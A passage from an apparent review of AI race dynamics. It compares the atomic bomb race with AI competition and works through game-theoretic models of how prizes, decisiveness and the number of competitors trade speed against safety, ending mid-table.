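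Ord gives the team credit for taking the danger seriously but criticises how it checked. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to go ahead. He suggests that a separate group should have done the analysis independently, and that another should have looked for the strongest case against proceeding. He compares the team's work with a later calculation at Los Alamos, where scientists predicted that a 1954 hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because a form of lithium that they had expected to stay inert took part in the reaction. They made this mistake even though they had spent longer on the calculation than the earlier team and knew more about fusion.

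The Bravo error shows that excellent physicists can be badly wrong about a bomb. It doesn't show that the earlier calculation was unreliable, because predicting the size of an explosion is a different problem from deciding whether a fire can sustain itself.

The question of whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere also didn't really test what people do when safety work causes delay. The first check was quick and the first test was still three years away, so nobody had to choose between a long delay and a small remaining risk. The danger was also easy to take seriously because all sides shared it. German scientists had a similar worry. Speer recalled that Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased that the planet he hoped to rule might burn.

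### What carries over to AI

| | Atomic bomb | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium and the plants to process it | Advanced chips |
| Main developers | Governments | Private companies |
| Income before the finish | None | Billions of dollars a year |
| What a thief still needs | Mines, reactors and factories | Chips to run the model |
| Proof of success | An explosion | No agreed test |

In both the nuclear and AI races, a few suppliers controlled something that every competitor needed. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. This slowed the Soviets but could not stop them, because low-grade ore is common. Control of chips may last longer, because countries cannot mine them as they can ore. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on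 widely available hardware.

In 1940 the Soviets noticed that well-known physicists had stopped publishing, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. AI companies now publish less than they used to, but Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear race. Ord thinks that even a company as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within two months to two years. He concludes that a developer cannot plan to build powerful AI first and then use its lead to make the AI safe, because it may have almost no lead.

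Uncertainty about rivals may be worse in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Satellites ended fears of a missile gap by letting the Americans count Soviet launchers, but photographs of a data centre do not show how good the model inside it is, and companies can use their best models privately for months. Rendall and colleagues also see a parallel with earlier exaggerated threats, since much of the lobbying about a Chinese race for superintelligence comes from technology companies that benefit from it. They do not find clear signs that China is behaving as if it were in such a race, but they warn that it may feel forced to join one if Americans keep insisting that the race exists.

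The nuclear and AI races differ greatly in who funds and owns the work. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Roosevelt or Truman could have ended the Manhattan Project with an order because one government was paying for everything, but no single person can stop several competing companies that way.

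The bomb also earned nothing before it was finished. A government had to commit about three-quarters of one per cent of a year's national income to something that might never work, and this kind of gamble deterred the Germans. AI companies sell each model while working on the next, so a developer that doubts the final prize still has a reason to continue. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the whole wartime bomb programme cost after adjusting for inflation.

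A stolen AI model could be put to use much faster than a stolen bomb design. The Soviets had Fuchs's detailed description of the bomb in October 1945 but needed almost four more years to build one, mainly because they had to obtain uranium and build the plants. A stolen model needs only chips to run, so without very good security, a lead in AI should be harder to keep than the lead in atomic bombs was.

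### The dispute over the comparison

Ord treats the history of the bomb as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which offers hints but not a map. Others draw firmer conclusions, but opposite ones. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI took the bomb as a model of success. AI Frontiers accepts that the bomb gave America unparalleled influence but argues against repeating the race, because the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before.

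Root uses game theory, as Cold War strategists did to study nuclear rivalry. His simplest game has the same structure as the one Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, but with sabotage instead of racing. Allowing for a first strike makes the situation even less stable. This result follows from the payoffs he chooses, so it shows how a race could go wrong but not how likely that is.

James Fearon, who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, rejects the usual comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed the world because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it or force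 it to give up its bombs. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win. Better AI would make a country stronger, but it could still lose to a nuclear-armed rival willing to run more risk.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one of them from arriving. Fearon thinks this would require thousands of steps to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, it would rise to about 90 per cent, which still leaves one chance in ten of losing a city. He concludes that reaching AGI first would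 not bring a military leap large enough to justify a panicked race.

This argument is strong for countries that already have nuclear weapons, but it is weak for those that don't and doesn't apply to a company whose rival pulls ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis. They also think Fearon is too quick to discount superintelligence because nobody can say what it would be like. They object mainly that the nuclear comparison leaves out the risk of losing control of advanced AI systems, which, unlike bombs, might pursue goals their makers never intended.

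Another dispute concerns deterrence. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, which is known as mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed an AI version, in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters any country from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* questions whether that threat is credible. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. History supports the second point, since the United States overestimated both Germany's progress toward a bomb and the size of the Soviet missile force.

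Even nuclear deterrence took years to become fairly stable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the Perry World House collection that the superpowers had time to work out their strategies, talk to each other's militaries and agree on ways to reduce misunderstandings. He fears that AI could change the balance within weeks or months. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), responds to this kind of uncertainty with a plan for the United States to survive a rival's breakthrough, rather than to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to take great risks to win the race.

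## How the prize changes speed and safety in formal models

Economists' models of patent races left out accidents, so a hurried invention was worth as much as a careful one. In most models of AI races, a developer can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but doing so may cause a catastrophe.

### The gap between first and second

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly, so a level of 0.3 means a 70 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

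If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team loses when another team wins. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ and chooses a safety of *s*. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety just below *s* − Δ, and would then expect to get about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. So it has no reason to overtake as long as:

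(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ

This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses a safety of Δ / *e*, or 1 if Δ / *e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a gap of 0.3, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
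| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the second team gets 0.3 if it stays behind, which is half the leader's safety of 0.6. It could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but winning would then be worth about 0.3 as well. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the second team could win with a safety of 0.5 and would do better than the 0.4 it gets by staying behind.

A larger gap has the same effect as lower enmity. A leader with a gap of 0.6 and an enmity of 1 is exactly as safe as one with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5. A winner-take-all race is therefore most dangerous when the competitors are close together, as the leading American developers are now. But the model includes no way to convert a lead of three months into a gap, so it can't be used to estimate how dangerous their race is.

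### Enmity and the division of the prize

Only the ratio of the loser's payoff to the winner's matters in this model, so enmity can represent how concentrated the prize is. If two firms compete for a market and the loser gets nothing, enmity is 1. If the winner gets two-thirds of the profit and the loser one-third, enmity is 0.5 because the loser gets half as much as the winner. With a gap of 0.3, dividing the market this way would cut the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent.

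This reading assumes that competitors care only about the prize. The owners and staff of a company that loses a commercial race are still alive, whereas the worst kind of disaster would kill them. Suppose they value survival at 9 and the prize at 1. Winning is then worth 10 and losing 9, so enmity is only 0.1, even though the winner takes the whole prize. A gap of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. Enmity is much higher if the losers expect the winner to dominate or destroy them, so in this model the strategic prize is far more dangerous than the commercial one.

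Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to test what happens if competitors agree in advance to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, every developer promises to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. If the winner gives away a share *t*, and developers regard those donations as *d* times as bad as a disaster, enmity shrinks to this fraction of its old value:

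(1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* × *d*)

Suppose that enmity is 1, the gap is 0.3, the winner gives away half, and *d* is 0.4. Enmity falls to 0.625 and the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.48. The donations reduce the value of winning from 1 to 0.8, but the AI is much more likely to work, so the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.38. The second team's rises from 0 to 0.14. Both gain, which helps explain why Bova and colleagues found that firms have most reason to join when the race is most dangerous. The plan's weakness is that a winner may become powerful enough to break its promise.

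### When the teams know less

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know no team's capability, even their own. The next table applies their formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1, so the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions equals the largest possible difference in capability. Each figure is the average chance of disaster.

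| | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Teams know only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Teams know everybody's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. The risk is also lower when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows its capability is low may decide that dropping its precautions is its only chance.

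If capability varies more between developers, precautions have less effect on who wins, so every kind of race becomes safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks, but they admit that outsiders can do little about this because it depends mostly on the technology.

### Prizes along the way

Developers can also earn rewards before a race ends, as AI companies do when they sell one model while building the next. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing well. The faster developer in each pair earns a small benefit at every step of the race and a large prize at the end. If the two are tied, they share both. A developer that ignores safety moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

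When the final prize is large and near, the small benefits hardly matter. Suppose an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast and has a 60 per cent chance of a setback. Two safe developers get half the prize each, or 0.5. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they finish sooner and then keep it only 40 per cent of the time. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets the whole prize if it avoids a setback. Measured per unit of time, the first developer's payoffs are:

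| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| First developer is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both were safe. At this speed, Han and colleagues find the same conflict whenever the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without any pressure. Below 33 per cent, they choose to be unsafe, which is also best for the group.

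The benefits at each step matter more when the final prize is distant. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and the benefit at 4 per step, so the benefits add up to the prize in a race of 2,500 steps. With a 60 per cent chance of a setback, unsafe developers took over in races much shorter than this, while safe developers took over in much longer ones. This supports the view that an industry with steady income and no visible finish line would be more careful, because a careless company would lose years of earnings. But if the risk of a setback is small, society can lose more than it gains from caution in a long race.

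Intermediate rewards can also make competitors spend more. In an all-pay contest, every team pays for its research, whether or not it wins. Suppose a team's chance of winning is:

*a* × *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

Here *x* is a team's spending, *y* is its rival's, *a* is the team's highest possible chance of winning, and *b* measures how hard the problem is. The prize is 100, *b* is 20, and *a* is 0.6 for team A and 0.4 for team B. Each team wants the highest chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money.

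Team A can keep spending until the two teams together have spent 40 (0.6 × 100 − 20). Team B's limit is 20 (0.4 × 100 − 20). If A spends 40, each unit B spent would return about two-thirds of a unit on average, so B stays out. The single prize leaves one serious competitor, with a 40 per cent chance of success.

If there is also an intermediate prize of 50 for a system that is useful but not dominant, and each team has at most a 0.4 chance of winning it instead, A's limit rises to 60 and B's to 40. B still stays out, but A spends 60, and its chance of winning the main prize rises to 45 per cent. An additional reward can therefore make a dominant system more likely. But if the money for the intermediate prize comes out of the main one, so that the prizes are 70 and 30, A would spend only 34.

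Spending also depends on the teams' goals. If A tried to maximize profit under the original single prize, it would spend only about 13, and B would find it worthwhile to spend about 7. The teams in this contest make no choice about safety, so the model can show who enters and how much they spend but not how dangerous the result is.

### When a small advantage decides the winner

Dividing the prize is one way to reduce the pressure on developers. The pressure also falls if a small advantage does less to decide who wins. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies this second factor separately. Each of *N* players chooses how few restrictions to place on its technology. Fewer restrictions make it stronger, but somewhere there is a threshold beyond which it causes a catastrophe for everybody, and nobody knows where. If player *i* chooses a strength of *x*ᵢ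 and no catastrophe happens, its chance of winning is:

*x*ᵢ^α / (*x*₁^α + *x*₂^α + … + *x*ₙ^α)

The exponent α measures decisiveness. Every player has an equal chance of winning when α is 0, and the strongest player is almost certain to win when α is very large. Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and the value of winning can be far smaller than that.

Suppose winning is worth 0.1, so a player would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it could gain by winning. Two players are equally strong, at a level that carries no risk, and one considers becoming 10 per cent stronger.

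| α | Chance of winning if 10% stronger | Extra catastrophe risk it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 10 | 72% | 2 percentage points |
| 50 | 99% | 4 percentage points |

The other player has the same temptation, so the two may repeat this, with the risk growing each time. Polborn shows that for any positive prize there is some level of decisiveness at which every player drops all optional restrictions. So even people who value their lives far more than the prize can race recklessly if a very small advantage is enough to win.

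In any stable outcome, all the players choose restrictions of the same strength, even if they value winning differently, because being more careful than the least careful player reduces one's own chances without making anybody safer. The player that most wants to win therefore determines how much restraint is possible. It is also always stable for all the players to have no restrictions, since nobody can reduce the danger alone once the others have dropped theirs. Polborn notes that the players may well settle on the safest stable outcome instead.

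The model also has a single threshold for all the technologies. If a careless player's system turns out to be safe, so does everyone else's, and a second careless player adds no danger. This assumption is reasonable for the question of whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because the physics was the same for everyone. It is less convincing for AI systems that different companies train in different ways.

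### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When the same total industry resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

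A simplified example shows one reason for this. A firm benefits from making its own AGI safe only if it develops AGI first. Each firm has a 50 per cent chance of that in a race between two equal firms, and a 10 per cent chance in a race among ten. A firm in the larger race therefore has less reason to spend on safety and more rivals to take the prize from.

They also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though they can expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off instead of better off. Dziuda explained in a university article on the research (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

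Suppose AGI is equally likely to be safe or disastrous. If it is safe, the winner gains 100 and the others get nothing. If it is disastrous, everyone loses 150.

| What happens | Expected payoff to the firm |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 |
| The firm builds it first | −25 |
| A rival builds it first | −75 |

The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it can't ensure that by dropping out. If it expects a rival to succeed, it can cut its expected loss from 75 to 25 by winning. This example assumes that the firm's AGI would be no more dangerous than its rival's and that the firm's effort doesn't make a disaster more likely. If racing raised the risk enough, dropping out would be better.

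Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could explain why AI companies ask for regulation while they invest billions in going faster. They might sincerely want a rule that slows everyone. Their behaviour also fits a wish to look responsible or to burden smaller rivals with costs.

The same critical number of firms determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AGI more dangerous. More resources always bring AGI sooner on average. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A limit on compute could therefore reduce safety in an industry with two or three developers and improve it in one with ten. The model doesn't give the critical number for the real industry, so it can't show whether governments should limit compute now.

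### A race through takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies several of these forces. It models a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. Each uses another 5 per cent for safety and the rest to serve customers.

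Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime, so a lab that takes longer to reach a given capability knows more about controlling it. But the lab also spends more months with a dangerous system, so delay is worthwhile only if the extra knowledge prevents more harm than the extra exposure causes.

#### The contest for the prize

The chance that lab *n* wins the commercial prize is:

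*p*ₙ = exp(−κ × *T*ₙ) / [exp(−κ × *T*₁) + exp(−κ × *T*₂) + … + exp(−κ × *T*_N)]

*T*ₙ is the number of months lab *n* takes to get through takeoff, *N* is the number of labs, and exp is the exponential function. κ measures how decisive a lead is. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ). If κ is 0, the prize is awarded at random, regardless of speed. If κ is very large, the first lab through takeoff is almost certain to win it.

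Gan sets κ at 0.075. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level. A three-month lead gives it a chance of about 38 per cent. So the calibrated race is far from winner-take-all, and even a modest reward for being early can produce a fast race.

#### When a racing lab stops speeding up

Labs that choose their own speed settle where:

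*V* = *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

- *V* is the value of a month, meaning how much the total hazard would fall if all the labs took one month longer.
- *N* is again the number of labs, here 3.
- *r* is the discount rate, the value a lab loses by waiting a month for its rewards, here 0.25 per cent.
- κ is again decisiveness, here 0.075.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain by the end of takeoff, here 0.5. It equals Π / (Π + *N* × *B*), where Π is the prize and *B* is what each lab has at the end even if it doesn't win.

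(A total hazard of *H* gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−*H*), so a total of 1.39 corresponds to 75 per cent.)

The condition follows from comparing what one lab gains and loses by arriving a month earlier. With three evenly matched labs, arriving a month early raises its chance of the prize from 33.3 to 35 per cent, which is worth 2.5 per cent of its total expected value. The shorter wait adds 0.25 per cent, for a total gain of 2.75 per cent. Because the other two labs haven't sped up, the total hazard rises by only a third of *V*. The lab keeps accelerating until that third reaches 2.75 per cent, when *V* is about 8.3 per cent.

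A rule that applies to all three labs changes both the benefit and the hazard of arriving earlier. If all three arrive a month earlier, no lab gains on another, so the only benefit is the 0.25 per cent from waiting less. The hazard now rises by the whole of *V*. The labs together would therefore accept a month's delay whenever it lowered the hazard by more than 0.25 per cent, while a racing lab would require a reduction 33 times as large.

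#### How decisiveness changes the result

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the decisiveness | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Full decisiveness (κ = 0.075) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half the decisiveness | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| No decisiveness | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
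| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Halving decisiveness cuts research by more than four-fifths but lengthens takeoff by less than a year. Takeoff lengthens so little because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, however slowly the labs go. Compute grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months, so even 0.06 per cent of it at the end is more than the labs' entire compute at the start. If investors stopped buying chips once progress slowed, takeoff would last much longer, and the labs might find the common rule much less attractive.

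In Gan's calculation, the share of risk attributed to the prize depends on which of two causes is removed first. Removing decisiveness first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that separate racing from a common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. Gan also tried the reverse order, first making each lab count the full hazard that its own research creates. Risk fell from 75 to 33 per cent with the prize still decisive, and removing decisiveness afterwards closed only 39 per cent of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent. Because the two causes multiply each other, neither the 91 nor the 39 per cent figure cleanly measures how much the prize matters.

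In Gan's model, racing reduces the benefit of extra safety work. If every lab spent 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, racing labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. Risk would fall to about 54 per cent, whereas the same safety spending under a common rule would reduce it to 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits from September 2026, will not slow the race.

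#### Why open source slows the labs

In Gan's model, complete openness slows the labs to the same pace as a common rule. If every lab immediately published every discovery about capability, no lab could get ahead, so research would not improve a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward, and each lab would weigh the whole hazard against the 0.25 per cent gain from waiting less. The condition becomes *V* = *r*, as it does under the common rule.

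In practice, openness is less complete. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals can also use the published work.

Another limitation is that the model's shared frontier advances with the labs' average research effort, so three labs that share everything progress no faster than one of them would alone. If sharing helped the labs improve on one another's work, as it helped the Cornish engineers, openness could speed up progress while making each lab less inclined to race, and the model doesn't show which effect would be larger. It also leaves out the danger that someone misuses a published AI model.

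#### What the numbers can and can't support

The 18 months and the 75 per cent at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. They are judgments for a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the decisiveness, κ, that made them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to go that fast, given everything else in the scenario. It can't prove that the contest drives them to that speed.

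The answer depends heavily on the assumed danger. When Gan refitted the model with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a racing lab demanded about 7 times as much safety from a month's delay as a common rule would, down from 33 times. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explained 44 per cent of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, labs would exceed the assumed speed even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, though the questions were not about a full-speed takeoff. People who think the danger is that low can't use this model to blame the speed of AI development on the prize.

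The labs' choice also depends on the length of takeoff. If takeoff at full speed lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make labs settle on spending half their compute on capability research. With κ kept at 0.075 and a nine-month takeoff, they would spend the maximum of 95 per cent. Delay protects them less in this case because it adds months of exposure to systems that are very dangerous in each month.

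The labs also choose one speed at the start and keep it, so they can't give up when they fall behind, relax when they are far ahead, or react to a rival's breakthrough, as the firms in some patent races could. They also ignore income from customers during takeoff, which is a central part of the case for many prizes.

### Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

In all of the models, a developer with no rival is more careful than two developers in a race, but the results for more than two developers differ between models.

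| Model | Effect of more competitors on risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, all capabilities known | Higher | The top two are closer together |
| Armstrong and colleagues, teams know only their own capability and it matters a lot | Lower | The winner is more likely to be strong and careful |
| Polborn, small prize | Lower beyond two | A small advantage is less likely to decide the winner |
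| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Higher | Firms move resources from safety to speed |
| Gan | Higher | Each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and counts less of the hazard |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know one another's capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent at an enmity of 1. The average gap between the top two teams shrinks from a third of the full range of capability to a sixth, which leaves the leader less room for safety. If teams know only their own capability and it can vary from 0 to 5, adding teams has the opposite effect. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut their precautions and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

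Polborn's finding that two is the worst number of competitors also depends on the prize being small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. By the paper's formula, competitors are equally tempted to go slightly further whether there are two or three of them if the value of winning equals that loss. If winning is worth more, three competitors are worse than two. Most companies presumably don't value a commercial prize that highly, but a government that regards defeat as the end of its country might.

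In Gan's model, catastrophe is 53 per cent likely with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan holds the industry's total hazard at any given speed constant as labs are added, so the increase comes entirely from labs racing harder. Gan also tried giving each lab its own fixed hazard. Adding labs beyond three could then make each lab slow down, but the total risk still rose in every case tested, from one lab to five, because more labs were running dangerous projects.

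Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an additional developer adds a new source of danger. In Polborn's model it doesn't, because all the technologies share one threshold. If different AI systems can fail in different ways, each additional developer adds another chance for something to go wrong. This seems closer to the truth for AI, which makes the models where risk rises with the number of competitors more persuasive. None of the models includes the danger of giving one company or country sole control of very powerful AI, so they can't show that a monopoly would be best overall.

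### When competitors wait for each other

Competition doesn't always lead firms to release products too soon. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose whether to release a system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. The first to release wins a larger share of the market. But a release reveals whether the system is safe, and the other firm can learn from this because the two systems work in similar ways.

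If private testing is reliable, a firm learns little from a rival's release, and a strong first-mover advantage can push both firms to release too early. If private testing is poor, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. Choi and colleagues find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms can go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the danger is high enough, neither firm would release early even if the two could decide together.

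When the firms' systems are more similar, each firm can learn more from its rival's experience, which is a reason to wait. But the rival's system is also more likely to be safe if the firm's own is, so a firm that waits could lose customers to a working product. Choi and colleagues find that greater similarity makes a rush more likely overall.

In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. This is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that has escaped its developer's control or helped somebody release a virus. The model also covers only the release of a finished system, while the most dangerous racing may happen during research that rivals never see.

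### What holds across the models

In all of these models that vary how much a competitor gains by being slightly ahead, a larger gain leads to more speed or less safety. The gain depends on enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, decisiveness in Polborn's and Gan's, the size of the final prize in the simulations by Han and colleagues, and the first mover's advantage in Choi and colleagues' work. The agreement is some evidence for the result because the models differ in many other ways. But they all assume that precautions slow a developer down or make its product weaker, which made this result likely from the start. If customers pay more for reliable AI, or if safety research also makes models more capable, the conflict between speed and safety would be smaller than any of these models assume.

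Fear of a shared catastrophe doesn't reliably stop a race, even among competitors who fully understand the danger, because a competitor that holds back protects its rivals as well as itself and may lose the prize to them. In Polborn's model, one player's restraint protects nobody once another has gone further. In Gan's model, if only one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The risk then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas it would fall to 6 per cent if all three followed the rule.

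The models support dividing the prize more clearly than they support adding competitors. The two are easy to confuse because an industry with many firms often has many prizes. Ten firms competing for one prize could be more dangerous than two, and two firms that could both expect good profits might be fairly careful. As the all-pay contest shows, adding a new reward to an undivided main prize could still speed up the race.

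Formal models lead to different conclusions about whether a race is safer when developers know more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that such knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. Gan cites work by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Both could be right, since a developer that learns a rival is close behind may be tempted to cut its precautions, but one that has promised to slow down needs some way to check that its rivals are slowing down too.

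## Whether competing developers can slow down

A developer that slows down alone may lose the prize to a rival, so most proposals for pacing (developing AI more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can keep up) ask several developers to slow down together. Whether they could depends largely on what each would do if the others slowed down. A developer that would use the chance to get ahead will keep an agreement only if somebody can punish it for cheating, while one that would prefer to slow down too only needs to be convinced that the others have done so.

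### Two games that look alike

Game theorists call the first situation a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to represent the case for racing. Each figure is what one competitor gets, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, even though both would be better off if they both held back. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because the developer that makes it gains by breaking it.

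The second situation is a coordination game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI is closer to this one:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Now racing is the better choice only against a rival that races, so if both developers hold back, neither gains by cheating. But if both race, neither gains by stopping alone, so the race can continue even though both would like it to end. With these payoffs, a developer does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in three.

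It is hard to tell from developers' statements whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world. Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange as a sign that each firm wants to slow down if its rivals do. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely give the same answers, because it also does better when everyone holds back than when everyone races. The difference would show only once the others had stopped, when a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing and one in a coordination game would stop too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be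 very hard to get, which is more of a worry in a prisoner's dilemma than in a coordination game.

### How danger changes the game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from the first table to the second in three steps. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both developers race, because racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, for example, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of capability.

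They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone and an AI system that escapes its maker's control gives nobody dominance. They also raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5, because competitors that cooperate could share safety research and would be less likely to go to war.

The last step, the increase from 3 to 5, matters most. After the first two steps, a competitor whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or holds back, and it still does better by racing if the rival races. A competitor with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. The increase to 5 also depends partly on ways to verify and enforce an agreement, which governments would have to create. So the second table may be a better description of the game states could create than of the one they are in now.

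Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a competitor should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic and warn that a country that assumes its rival will race may cause the race it fears.

A simple calculation makes a stronger case for the coordination game because it doesn't rely on benefits from cooperation. Suppose one of two rival developers builds an AI system. If the system is safe, its developer gains 1 and the rival loses 1. With probability *p* the system is disastrous, whichever developer builds it, and each loses *C*. If neither builds it, both get 0.

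If the rival has stopped, a developer that goes on alone expects:

(1 − *p*) − *p* × *C*

This is less than 0, so stopping is better, whenever *p* is greater than 1 / (1 + *C*).

| Catastrophe compared with the gain from winning | Chance of catastrophe above which each would stop if the other did |
|---|---|
| Equally large | 50% |
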